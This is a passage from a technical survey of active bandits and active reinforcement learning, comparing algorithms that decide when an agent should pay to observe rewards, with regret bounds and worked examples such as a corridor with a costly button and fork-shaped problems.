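$$c\,\hat m < \alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}}_n(\hat\imath).$$

The right-hand side contains the regret the agent expects, given its current belief, if it commits now to the leading arm $\hat\imath$. The constant $\alpha > 0$ sets how readily the agent pays. If the inequality holds, a standard bandit algorithm chooses the arm to query. Otherwise, the agent plays the leading arm for the rest of the run without paying again.

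To estimate $\hat m$, the number of further observations a trailing arm needs to catch up, the agent adds one to each trailing arm's number of observations and multiplies by the gap between that arm's estimate and the leader's. It squares the smallest of these products, doubles it and rounds up, with a minimum of 1. Suppose the runner-up has 10 observations and trails by 0.2. One more observation moves its average by at most about 1/11, so it needs a net 2.2 moves in its favour. Good and bad results partly cancel, as in a random walk, so the number of observations needed grows with the square of that distance, and the estimate is $2 \times 2.2^2 = 9.68$, rounded up to 10. If the agent expects to lose 0.05 per step by committing now, with 9,900 steps left, the expected regret is 495, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it will spend up to 49.5. Ten queries cost 20 at $c = 2$, so it keeps paying. At $c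 = 50$ they cost 500, so it stops.

Krueger and colleagues tested MCCH and the multi-step knowledge gradient on arms with rewards of 0 and 1, over 10,000 steps, at prices of $c = 2$ and $c = 50$. Every method used the bandit algorithm DMED to choose arms. They added two baselines that ignore the price. In one, the agent queries at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, or about ten times in 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent stops querying once DMED has narrowed the choice to one arm. Both baselines did badly in some tests. MCCH never quite beat the best of its rivals, but its performance held up better when the price changed.

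On the six-armed problem at $c = 2$, MCCH had slightly lower average regret than an agent that used DMED and stopped querying at a time fixed in advance. MCCH's regret also varied much less with $\alpha$ than the other agent's did with the stopping time. This lower sensitivity is useful in practice because the best stopping time depends on the gaps between the arms, which the agent doesn't know. Still, results from two query costs and one closely studied bandit are limited evidence of robustness.

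### Upper and lower bounds with the price in them

The $n^{2/3}$ rate had already appeared in work on the model in which the learner can also buy the rewards of arms it doesn't play. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, allowed the rewards in that model to follow any pattern, even one that an opponent designed. Their algorithm has worst-case regret of order

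$$(cK\ln K)^{1/3}\,n^{2/3} + \sqrt{n \ln K},$$

and their lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on this apart from logarithmic factors. At $c = 0$ only the second term remains, which is the usual regret of a learner that sees every arm for free. Because the rewards might change at any time, the learner has to spread its purchases over the whole run.

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that regret in the problem posed by Krueger and colleagues must be at least of order $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. In their proof, the arms are coins, all fair except one that lands heads with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, where $\varepsilon = (c/n)^{1/3}$. After $m$ observations, the probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt m$ from what it would be if every coin were fair. An agent with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2 = (n/c)^{2/3}$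 observations therefore can't reliably find the biased coin, and it loses about $n\varepsilon = c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. Buying $(n/c)^{2/3}$ observations also costs $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$, so the agent can't avoid a loss of that order. The proof as written needs more than six coins, and with many coins the constant in front is only about 0.1, so the bound establishes the growth rate but gives little information about the regret at a given horizon.

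Tucker and colleagues give three algorithms:

- **Fixed-N** takes a bandit algorithm whose regret after $m$ observed steps is at most $B\sqrt m$, for some constant $B$, runs it with queries for the first $(nB/2c)^{2/3}$ steps, and then continues without them. The number of queries comes from the same minimisation as above, with $B$ in place of 1. Its regret is of order $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$, provided that the average regret per step after the queries stop is no higher than it was before.
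- **Worth-it-Width** makes the agent stop when it is confident which arm is best, or when it is confident that the remaining differences are smaller than a width $w = (8c\ln(2Kn/\delta)/n)^{1/3}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the confidence bounds fail. Below that width, committing to the wrong arm costs less than finding the right one.
- **Delta Max Regret** uses an upper bound on future regret. The agent pays if one more observation would lower that bound by at least $c$.

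Other one-step rules can fail to make even a first query. Delta Max Regret also considers only one query at a time, but it avoids this problem because it uses an upper bound on regret based on confidence intervals. Every observation lowers that bound, even when the leading arm stays the same, and the earliest observations lower it most.

The constants in the guarantees are cautious. For the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which plays the arm whose average reward could plausibly be highest, Tucker and colleagues set $B = 8\sqrt{K\ln(Kn/\delta)}$. With two arms, 10,000 steps, $c = 1$ and their choice of $\delta = 0.5$, Fixed-N then queries on about 3,200 steps, while the rough formula with $B = 1$ gives about 290.

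### How the rules compared

Tucker and colleagues tested the algorithms on two arms with average rewards of $0.5 \pm \Delta/2$, at $c = 1$ and horizons of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Fixed-N had the same regret at every gap because it makes the same number of queries however easy the problem is. Delta Max Regret always did at least as well as Worth-it-Width, and much better when the gap was small. Neither Delta Max Regret nor MCCH was best in every setting. MCCH stopped querying earlier and committed to the wrong arm much more often, which adds little regret when the gap is small or the horizon is short. Delta Max Regret was better for wider gaps and longer runs.

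The ranking of the algorithms also depends on the price of a query. Tucker and colleagues tested prices from 0.01 to 100 in their supplement, and found that Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width did better than MCCH at $c \le 1$, while MCCH did better at higher prices. The original experiments used prices of 2 and 50, both in the range where MCCH does better, so its robustness there doesn't extend to low prices. But MCCH does better on short problems. In bandits of at most 40 steps, all three new algorithms did worse than chance at their usual settings. Fixed-N and Delta Max Regret caught up only when the team raised $\delta$ so far that it no longer made sense as a probability.

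Delta Max Regret is most useful when each step comes with a context, a description that affects the rewards. The agent should then no longer stop paying for good, because one user's response may be worth paying to see even if the previous user's was not. Tucker and colleagues tested this on records from Yahoo's front page, where the agent chose among 20 articles for each of 1,000 visits and could pay 0.01 or 0.1 to see the result. Delta Max Regret did as well as a regression model that had trained on all the data for free. Fixed-N did worse because it made more queries than it needed. The agent also didn't need to know the horizon. It could start with a guess and double it each time the run went past it, without hurting performance.

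### Unequal prices and easier problems

*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) allows each arm to have its own price $c_i$. It first strengthens the exchange argument by showing that any policy can be replaced by one that makes all its queries first, then plays a single arm, with no higher expected regret in any bandit, whatever the agent's prior. To do this, the agent simulates the original policy, carries out only the steps with queries, and then commits to an arm drawn at random from those the original policy would have played without a query.

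For independent arms, their algorithm C3-GP has worst-case regret of order

$$\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^{1/3} n^{2/3}$$

up to logarithms, and they prove a matching lower bound. So one expensive arm adds its own price to the sum and does not make the whole problem expensive. With five arms at 0.1 and a sixth at 50, the sum is 50.5. An agent that treated every arm as costing 50 would have a sum of 300 and a bound about 1.8 times as high.

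When all prices equal $c$, the bound becomes $(cK)^{1/3}n^{2/3}$, which agrees with the rough calculation for $K$ arms. Fixed-N also scales as $K^{1/3}$, apart from logarithms, because Tucker and colleagues raise the constant $B$ to the power 2/3, and $B$ grows as $\sqrt K$ for UCB. Schur and colleagues nevertheless present their power of 1/3 as an improvement on that power of 2/3. C3-GP does improve on the bound for Worth-it-Width, which is proportional to $K$.

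All these rates describe the worst case, in which the gap between the arms shrinks as the horizon grows. If the gaps stay fixed, regret needs to grow only as $\ln n$. For normally distributed rewards, Schur and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{c^*}{\Delta_{\min}^2} + \sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\Delta_i + c_i}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $c^*$ is the price of querying the best arm, $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest of these gaps. With the gaps of the six-armed problem and $c = 2$, the expression is about 207. With free rewards it is about 18. Almost a quarter of the 207 comes from observing the best arm, which adds nothing to regret in an ordinary bandit.

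An agent may not know whether its rewards come from fixed distributions. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives an algorithm for paid observations that handles both cases. Its worst-case regret is of the same order as that of the algorithm of Seldin and colleagues, and its regret is proportional to $\ln n$ when the distributions are fixed. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) also covers both cases when rewards depend on a context with $d$ features, where the worst-case regret is of order $(cKd)^{1/3}n^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors.

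Free observations change the growth rate of the total cost only if there are enough of them. In contextual bandits, *The Cost of Information* (2026) finds a threshold below which they reduce the total cost without changing its growth rate. The rough calculation suggests that the threshold in a plain bandit is about $n^{2/3}$ free observations, or about 460 in a run of 10,000 steps. After $F$ free observations, the remaining error adds about $n/\sqrt F$ to the total cost, which is less than $n^{2/3}$ only when $F$ exceeds $n^{2/3}$.

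An agent can also save queries if similar arms have similar rewards, since querying a cheap arm then provides information about an expensive neighbour. Schur and colleagues tested C3-GP on 50 such arms over 2,000 steps. As one arm's price rose, C3-GP's regret hardly changed, while that of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width increased. The setup favoured C3-GP, because the team ran both older algorithms as though every arm had the highest price, and Worth-it-Width ignores similarities between arms. But C3-GP also had lower regret when every query cost the same.

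## A corridor with a costly button, where ordinary exploration never pays

Bandit rules such as MCCH use a separate calculation to decide whether to pay. A programmer could instead make paying one more action and rely on the agent's usual exploration method to try it often enough. In practice, agents using the standard methods either never pay or pay without regard to what the information is worth, even though these methods are meant to make an agent try actions whose value it doesn't yet know.

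*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with an agent in a corridor. The agent starts in the second cell from the left and can move left or right. A coin in the leftmost cell gives a small reward, a coin in the rightmost cell gives a large one, and the other cells give nothing. In the easy version, the agent sees every reward. In the hard version, it sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which reduces its total reward. The agent receives the coin's reward whether or not it sees it, so the best policy is to walk to the rightmost coin and ignore the button. But an agent that has never pushed the button has no evidence that the rightmost coin is better.

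The following numbers are illustrative. The corridor has ten cells, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and collecting one ends the episode. The button is in the starting cell. Pushing it takes one step, carries a penalty of 0.2 and makes the coin rewards visible for the rest of the episode. In the original, the penalty applies at every step while monitoring is on. With a discount factor of 0.95, the large coin, eight steps away, is worth $0.95^7 = 0.698$ at the start. The small coin, one step away, is worth 0.1.

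### Optimism

An optimistic agent assumes that anything it hasn't tested is as good as possible until it learns otherwise. Suppose the agent knows the map and assumes that each coin is worth 1. If it can see rewards, it goes left first, because the nearer coin looks better. It receives 0.1 and lowers its estimate for that coin. In the next episode it goes right and finds the 1, so it learns the best policy in two episodes.

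In the version with the button, the agent has four sensible plans:

| Plan | Value if both coins were worth 1 | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0.1 |
| Go right | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Push, then go left | 0.75 | −0.105 |
| Push, then go right | 0.463 | 0.463 |

The agent again goes left and earns 0.1, but this time it sees only ⊥. It has no reason to lower its estimate, so it goes left in every later episode. Over 100 episodes it earns about 60 less than the best policy.

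A single push would end the loop. If the agent pushed and then went left, it would see the 0.1, and from the next episode on it would go right without pushing. It would lose 0.205 once and gain 0.598 in every later episode. This would work only by luck, because the agent would never have checked the large coin. If that coin were worth only 0.05, the agent would keep walking the length of the corridor to collect it.

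More informative rewards in the empty cells don't help. Parisi and colleagues consider a corridor where every empty cell gives a visible penalty, which shrinks as the agent gets closer to the large coin at the right end. The optimistic agent still goes left, because it expects the same reward from both coins and reaching the nearer one ends the penalties sooner.

The failure is general. In any model $M$ of the environment that the agent treats as known,

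$$Q_M(s, a, \text{query}) = Q_M(s, a, \text{no query}) - c,$$

where $Q_M$ is the expected return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. An agent that already knows the model has nothing to learn from a query. As Schulze and Evans put it, optimism treats the most favourable model as if it were known, so the agent never queries.

Some optimistic methods query occasionally. The UCB algorithm can treat "act" and "act and query" as separate actions and add to each a bonus of $\sqrt{2 \ln t / N}$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N$ is how often the agent has taken that action. The bonus grows for actions the agent has neglected, so it eventually queries. But the number of queries doesn't depend on how useful they are. In a bandit with a single arm, where there is no decision to improve, the agent queries about 310 times in 10,000 steps at a price of 0.2 and about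 four times at a price of 2.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, picks a model at random, weighted by how probable the agent believes each one is, and follows the best policy for that model. It often explores better than optimism in ordinary problems. But the same equation applies here, because querying only loses $c$ in any model the agent draws.

In the corridor, though, suppose the agent believes that each coin is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. It draws a value for each coin, and in about 35% of episodes the right-hand coin looks better, so it goes right. It earns 0.31 on average, which is better than the optimistic agent's 0.1. But it never pushes the button, so its belief never changes, and after a million episodes it still goes right 35% of the time.

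According to Parisi and colleagues, this failure occurs only if the actions that reveal the rewards are suboptimal in every model the agent considers possible. If the agent thought the button might give a reward, it would push the button a few times and see some coins before learning otherwise. In active reinforcement learning, the agent knows the cost from the start, so it doesn't make even those few pushes.

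### Random exploration

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The usual way to explore is to take a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and the action with the highest estimate otherwise.

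If the table has separate entries for acting with and without a query, each action's correct value is $c$ lower with a query. Schulze and Evans point out that the agent therefore learns not to query any action, and fails whenever it needs to see some rewards many times. After learning this, it queries only on random steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, half of the random steps include a query, so the agent makes about 500 queries in 10,000 steps, regardless of where it is.

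That might be enough in the short corridor. An agent that moved entirely at random would push the button and then reach the large coin in about 5% of episodes, and if each coin's value is fixed, the agent needs to see it only once. If the values varied from episode to episode, it would need to see each coin many times. In theory, Q-learning finds the best policy if it fills in the missing rewards from a model of the rewards it has seen and never stops exploring. But the agent then keeps paying for random queries indefinitely. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the random queries stop whether or not the agent has learned enough.

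### Rewards for novelty

Another approach, intrinsic motivation, gives the agent an extra internal reward for visiting unfamiliar states or being surprised. This would get the agent to the far end of the corridor, because it has not been there before. There it collects the large coin and sees ⊥. The novelty bonus then fades, and the agent still has its original guess about the coin.

The bonus could also be based on a separate count of visits to each cell with monitoring on. In the version that Parisi and colleagues tested, the bonus was $0.01/\sqrt{N}$, while each step with monitoring on reduced the reward by 0.2. Even on a first visit, the bonus offset only a twentieth of that penalty. With a much larger bonus, the agent may explore for too long.

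Their closest test to the corridor was a row of six states in which a current often pushes the agent back to the left, with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. The button was in the leftmost state. In one run of 40,000 steps, the purely optimistic agent hardly visited any state with monitoring on. Agents that also took random steps, including those with UCB or novelty bonuses, did somewhat better but still never visited most states with monitoring on. That test doesn't isolate the effect of the button, because the current makes the optimistic agent fail even when it can see every reward. Grids without random movement give cleaner evidence, since optimism worked very well there when rewards were visible and failed when the agent had to pay to see them.

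### Why exploring the map is different

Optimism works for unknown transitions because the agent sees the next state for free. If its model is too optimistic and predicts that a door leads to the coin, the agent walks through, sees where it ends up and corrects the model. An agent that never pays to see a coin's value can therefore still learn the whole layout of the corridor.

Krueger and colleagues note that an agent sometimes does best by learning the transitions first and paying to see rewards afterwards. Suppose a robot goes through an unfamiliar door into a new room, with 200 episodes to go. If the door always leads there, knowing the room's reward could help in every remaining episode. If it leads there once in a hundred times, the robot can expect to return only about twice. It can go through the door a few more times without paying, then decide whether to pay to see the reward. A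 bandit has no transitions to learn, so waiting has no such advantage.

In reward-free exploration, a separate branch of theory, the agent first learns the map without seeing any rewards, then has to find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove a tight lower bound on the amount of exploration this takes. Their agent receives the reward function for free, however, while an agent in active reinforcement learning still has to pay to see rewards after it has learned the map.

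In an ordinary bandit, an agent gives up only the reward it could have earned from a better arm, while an active bandit adds a query cost that applies even to the best arm. So an agent that has settled on an arm in an ordinary bandit keeps seeing its rewards and finds out if its estimate was too high, but an agent that has stopped querying in an active bandit doesn't. Krueger and colleagues add that a bandit agent should explore apparently inferior arms only if it queries them. In an MDP with unknown transitions, an action taken without a query can still be useful because the agent sees where it leads.

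### What would make the agent pay

The most direct remedy is to plan over beliefs, because the plan then includes what the agent would do after each possible observation. Without pushing the button, the agent that considers any value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each coin would go left, for an expected 0.5 per episode against 0.349 for going right. If it pushes the button and then goes left, it can switch to the right-hand coin in later episodes if the left one turns out to be worth less than 0.349. The option to switch is worth $0.349^2/2 = 0.061$ in each later episode. Pushing the button lowers the agent's return by 0.2, and the delay lowers it by another 0.025, so the push is worthwhile if at least four more episodes follow.

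In this corridor the agent sees 0.1 and goes right from then on. Checking the right-hand coin as well would be worthwhile only if 31 or more episodes remained. Schulze and Evans tried this kind of planning with a tree search called BAMCP++.

An agent can also keep a familiar method for choosing actions and add a separate rule for queries. Krueger and colleagues did this with posterior sampling. In one version, the agent queries each action in each state up to $N$ times, and before every episode it picks $N$ by simulating how different limits would perform in an environment drawn from its belief. On a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, this did better than estimating the value of each reward separately, because an agent using separate estimates earned higher rewards but made too many queries. At the higher of the two query prices, an agent that never queried also did remarkably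 well, probably in part because its prior was optimistic about the rewards. The team warned against reading the results as a rigorous evaluation. Schulze and Evans gave a Q-learner a similar rule, with a fixed $N$.

Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from reward. Their Directed Exploration-Exploitation algorithm sends the agent to whichever combination of state and action it has visited least, so it eventually pushes the button. It learned the best policy in most of their tests, but the scores come from test episodes and leave out the cost of requesting rewards during training. On a six-by-six grid where each request cost 0.2, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, at a total cost of about 1,500. An agent that walked straight to the large coin in every episode would have earned only about 1,360 in that time. The method finds good policies, but its request costs are far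 too high under active reinforcement learning's definition of return.

Optimism can work if the agent is optimistic about something it can always check. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues set aside some episodes in which the agent is optimistic about its chance of seeing a reward it has never seen. The agent always knows whether it received a number or ⊥, so experience corrects its estimate of that chance if it is too high.

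The last remedy is to choose actions for the information they provide as well as for their reward. *The End of Optimism* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) shows why this can matter even when every reward is visible. In its example, each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of two unknown numbers, whose true values are 1 and 0. The first arm's average equals the first number. The second arm's average is 0.99 times the first number plus 0.02 times the second, so it is very slightly worse. The third arm's average equals the second number, which makes it by far the worst arm but also the quickest way to tell the other two apart. The lowest achievable regret over $n$ steps grows like $8 \ln n$ if the agent can use the third arm and like $200 \ln n$ if it can't.

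Agents that use optimism or posterior sampling abandon the third arm too early, and Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that such agents can end up arbitrarily far from the best achievable regret. In simulations of this example, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that methods that weigh an arm's likely loss against the information it gives did much better than either approach. A query in active reinforcement learning is a more extreme case, because without it the agent learns nothing about rewards. Parisi and colleagues expect information gain to overcome some of the limitations of optimism, but they did not test it. Methods based on information gain maintain an explicit belief over possible environments, and updating that belief can be intractable even in small problems.

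## Which rewards are worth buying on a path with one fork

In a bandit, the agent has to decide how long to keep querying. In a problem with several states, it must also decide where to query, because only some rewards are ever worth paying to see. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems, Late Fork and Early Fork. In both, each move always has the same effect, and the agent knows the layout but not the rewards.

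In Late Fork, the agent walks from state 0 along a single path to state $N$, the fork, where it chooses between two actions. With $N = 4$ there are five states. The agent takes the same four actions in every episode and then one of the two at the fork, so there are six unknown rewards. In Early Fork, the agent chooses between two branches at state 0 and has no later choices. If each branch is five steps long, there are ten unknown rewards.

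Every policy in Late Fork takes the first four actions, so they are unavoidable. The starting position in chess is also unavoidable, because every game passes through it exactly once. Krueger and colleagues designed the long-Y, a problem similar to Late Fork, in which a long corridor splits in two at the end and only the last two states are worth querying.

### When a reward can change a decision

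Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ during an episode, and let $r(s,a)$ be the average reward for doing so. The difference in expected return between two policies is

$$V(\pi) - V(\pi') = \sum_{s,a} \big(d^{\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi'}(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a).$$

For an unavoidable action in Late Fork, $d$ is 1 under both policies, so its reward cancels in the sum. If the agent learns that the reward at state 2 averages 0.9 rather than 0.1, it expects to earn 0.8 more per episode whichever branch it takes. In Early Fork, a policy takes either all five actions on the left branch or all five on the right, so all ten rewards affect the comparison.

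Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and the agent has a separate Beta(1,1) belief about each success rate. In Late Fork, an agent that learned the exact rate $p$ of one fork action would choose that action whenever $p$ was above 1/2 and the other action otherwise. This would raise its expected reward at the fork from 1/2 to 5/8, a gain of 0.125 per episode. In Early Fork, each branch has an expected total of 2.5, and learning any one of the ten rates exactly is also worth 0.125 per episode, because the agent can take the branch with that rate when the rate is above 1/2 and the other branch otherwise. Over 100 episodes, knowing the first reward's exact rate is therefore worth 12.5 in Early Fork and nothing in Late Fork, although the agent is equally unsure about that rate in both.

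This assumes that the agent's beliefs about the rewards are independent and that it must play every episode. If a high reward at state 0 made a high reward for one of the fork actions more likely, the agent could learn about the fork by querying at state 0. If the agent could skip an episode, Late Fork's path would become one branch of an Early Fork whose other branch was empty, and every reward on the path would matter.

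In larger problems, the policies worth considering take many avoidable actions about equally often. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two policies that disagree only in two states, which they reach in at most a fraction $3\varepsilon$ of episodes. An algorithm that estimates each policy's value separately puts most of its effort into a state where the policies do the same thing. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the paper's bounds imply that estimating only the difference between the two values cuts the variance more than 600-fold.

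That saving applies to rewards. An agent that doesn't know the transitions must also learn how often it reaches each of the two states, because each of the two policies takes the better action in a different state. Narang and colleagues show that this takes a number of episodes at least proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, though it needs no queries.

*Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference $d^{\pi} - d^{\pi'}$ the "reward sensitivity" of an action at a given step. It is zero for an unavoidable action. The learner in the paper starts with stored data and can request simulated samples from any state at any step, but a collaborator with a fixed policy chooses the action. It concentrated its requests on the policy comparisons that were still in doubt, and found a near-optimal policy with 3 to 22 times fewer requests than learners that spread them evenly or sent them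 where data was scarce.

### Passing some states without paying

A bandit agent makes all its queries first and then never queries again. The agent in Late Fork shouldn't query at states 0 to 3, should query at the fork, and after returning to state 0 shouldn't query again until it reaches the fork. In a version with two unavoidable actions and 20 episodes, Schulze and Evans found that their tree search, BAMCP++, alternated between not querying and querying in this way, as a Bayes-optimal agent would.

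The exchange argument for bandits moves each query to an earlier step, which is possible because every arm is available at every step. In Late Fork, the agent can't take a fork action at state 0, so it can't make the query there. The argument still works across episodes, because each episode is one pull of a two-armed bandit plus a fixed amount of reward. The agent should therefore query at the fork for some number of episodes and then never again.

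Suppose a query costs $c = 0.5$ and the agent wants three observations of each reward it buys. Querying all six actions takes 18 queries and costs 9, while querying only the two fork actions takes six queries and costs 3. The best possible return in Schulze and Evans's fork problems is 1 per episode, so the 12 wasted queries cost as much as the agent could earn in six perfect episodes.

### One limit for every action

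Krueger and colleagues based their algorithms for problems with several states on posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a new reward function from its belief at the start of each episode. Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013) proved regret bounds for this method in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. The simplest way to add queries is to query each state-action pair the first $N$ times the agent visits it, but this requires a way to choose $N$.

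This example uses Late Fork with four unavoidable actions, 100 episodes, $c = 0.5$ and the same Beta(1,1) beliefs. The agent queries each fork action $N$ times, which takes $2N$ episodes, and then always chooses the one with the higher estimate. The expected gain in each later episode is $\frac{N}{6(N+1)}$. The table shows the total gain over never querying, after query costs.

| $N$ | Querying only at the fork | Querying every action |
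|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 8.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 7.50 | −2.50 |

If the agent queries only at the fork, three queries per action are best. If it has to use the same limit $N$ everywhere, raising $N$ by one costs three times as much, and the best limit is one. Even with that limit, it earns 3.58 less than it would by querying only at the fork, partly because it pays for four useless observations and partly because it learns less about the fork.

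The waste matters less in a long run, because the number of useless queries stays fixed while the agent has more episodes to use what it has learned. On the fork problems, a shared limit did worse than BAMCP++ in 30-episode runs but better in 50-episode runs. Schulze and Evans add that the limit did well partly because all their rewards were 0 or 1. If one reward had a variance of 1 and another a variance of 1,000, the agent would need far more observations of the noisier one.

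The agent can choose $N$ without hand-tuning by simulating different limits in environments drawn from its belief, a method that Krueger and colleagues call Simulated Query Rollout (SQR). Each simulation includes the agent's learning, and the agent picks the $N$ with the highest average return after query costs. SQR therefore accounts for everything the agent gives up to learn, including the episodes it spends reaching the states it wants to query. But each simulation is as long as the real run, so the agent can compare only a few values of $N$.

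ASQR, a version that needs less computation, assumes that the agent can learn each queried reward without visiting the state. The agent can rerun ASQR before every episode and lower $N$ as the remaining time shrinks. Both versions set one limit for all actions, so neither can leave out the unavoidable ones.

### A separate limit for each action

The alternative is to estimate what each reward is worth on its own. Krueger and colleagues define the value of information about a reward $R(s,a)$ as

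$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{P(\mathcal M)}\big[V_{\mathcal M}(\pi_{\text{inf}}) - V_{\mathcal M}(\pi_{\text{ign}})\big].$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is an environment drawn from the agent's belief $P(\mathcal M)$, and $V_{\mathcal M}(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in it. The informed policy $\pi_{\text{inf}}$ is the best policy for an agent that knows $R(s,a)$, and the ignorant policy $\pi_{\text{ign}}$ is the best for one that doesn't. The algorithm computes both policies' expected returns in each drawn environment and averages the difference.

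There are two ways to set up the comparison. In "Greedy VOI", the ignorant agent is the current one, and the informed agent has the same beliefs but also knows $R(s,a)$. In "Omniscient VOI", the informed agent knows every reward and the ignorant agent knows every reward except $R(s,a)$. With the Beta(1,1) beliefs, the two estimates per episode are:

| Reward | Greedy | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fork, unavoidable action | 0 | 0 |
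| Late Fork, either fork action | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Early Fork, any action | 0.125 | 0.019 |

Both estimates are zero for the unavoidable actions, and a shared limit does not account for this. For the other actions, the estimates differ because the rewards are partly substitutes for one another. Knowing all ten rewards in Early Fork would be worth 0.366 per episode, but the ten greedy estimates add up to 1.25 and the ten omniscient estimates to 0.19.

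The greedy estimate can also be far too low. Suppose the agent knows that the left branch of Early Fork has an average total of 3.1 but hasn't learned any of the five rewards on the right, whose expected total is 2.5. Learning one of them could raise the right branch's expected total to 3 at most, which is still below 3.1, so the greedy estimate is zero for each. Learning all five would be worth about 0.06 per episode, or 60 over 1,000 episodes. The medical trial had the same difficulty, and *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proved that the value of information for a decision need not have diminishing returns. The omniscient estimate is above zero in this example, since an agent that already knew the other four rewards might need the fifth to decide.

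Krueger and colleagues convert either estimate into a limit on the number of queries,

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}[R(s,a)]}{c},$$

where $E$ is the number of episodes left and $k$ sets how eager the agent is to query. Multiplying both sides by $c$ shows what $k$ does. At $k = 1$, the agent may spend as much on observing a reward as it would gain from knowing that reward exactly, which leaves no profit even if the queries removed all doubt.

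In Late Fork with 100 episodes left, the greedy estimate gives a limit of 25 queries for each of the two fork actions and the omniscient estimate gives about 8, while the best number in the earlier table was 3. Making all 50 greedy queries would cost 25, but perfect knowledge of both fork actions is worth only 16.7 over 100 episodes. The agent would make fewer excess queries if it recalculated the limit as it learned, because both $E$ and the value of further information fall.

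The formula assumes perfect information, but the agent buys noisy samples one at a time. Krueger and colleagues planned to replace it with the expected value of sample information. The formula also ignores how many episodes it takes to reach a state. This matters little in the fork problems, because the agent passes the fork in every episode anyway. But if the agent can reach a state in only one episode in 100, observing its reward 25 times takes about 2,500 episodes, during which the agent may be giving up better rewards elsewhere. The learner avoids this delay in the problem that Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study in *Which Rewards Matter?*, because it can label any state in a stored data set without reaching it.

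### Three test problems

Krueger and colleagues tested these methods on the long-Y, on a chain of ten states, and on a four-by-four grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along its diagonal. They took the chain from *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) and made its transitions deterministic. The agent starts at the left end, can move left or right, and earns a reward only by going right all the way. An agent that moved at random would make the nine right moves in a row about once in 500 episodes.

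Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a query cost of 1 or 10. The agent knew the transitions, and its belief about each average reward was a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The team set $k = 1$ and compared the new methods with two simple baselines. One queried each state-action pair up to 25 times, and the other could use the same total number of queries on any pairs. The team tuned these query limits by hand on earlier experiments, which they note would not generally be possible in a real application.

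The separate estimates did best on the long-Y because the agent didn't query the unavoidable states. On the chain, they did worse than the ASQR methods because the agent made extra queries, and the results on the grid were similar. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller $k$ might have helped, which is consistent with the arithmetic for Late Fork.

With separate estimates, the agent also made relatively few of its queries in the early episodes, when information is most useful. The team used a single drawn environment for each estimate, and in many draws knowing the reward makes no difference. In Late Fork, for example, the greedy estimate from a single draw is zero half the time, because knowing the rate would not change the agent's choice. Averaging over more draws would make the agent query earlier.

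An agent that never queried did well on the chain at a query cost of 10. Krueger and colleagues point to its optimistic prior and the difficulty of the task, but the query cost probably matters too. If the reward at the end of the chain is 1, an agent can earn at most 4,096 in 4,096 episodes. Querying each of the chain's 20 state-action pairs 25 times would cost 5,000, so an agent that learned the best policy this way would still end up with less than one that never queried and earned nothing.

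Although they are cautious about the evidence, Krueger and colleagues conclude that it helps to update the query strategy during the run and to query some actions more than others. Another reason for caution is that they designed the long-Y, where the separate estimates performed best, to contain many states not worth querying.

All of these methods need a model of the environment. Krueger and colleagues expect that an agent without one would find it hard to learn which actions are unavoidable, although they suggest that counting visits could help. But counts alone would be ambiguous, because an agent that always turns left at the fork takes that action once per episode, as often as each of the four actions it can't avoid.

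## Tree search that learns when a query pays: BAMCP++

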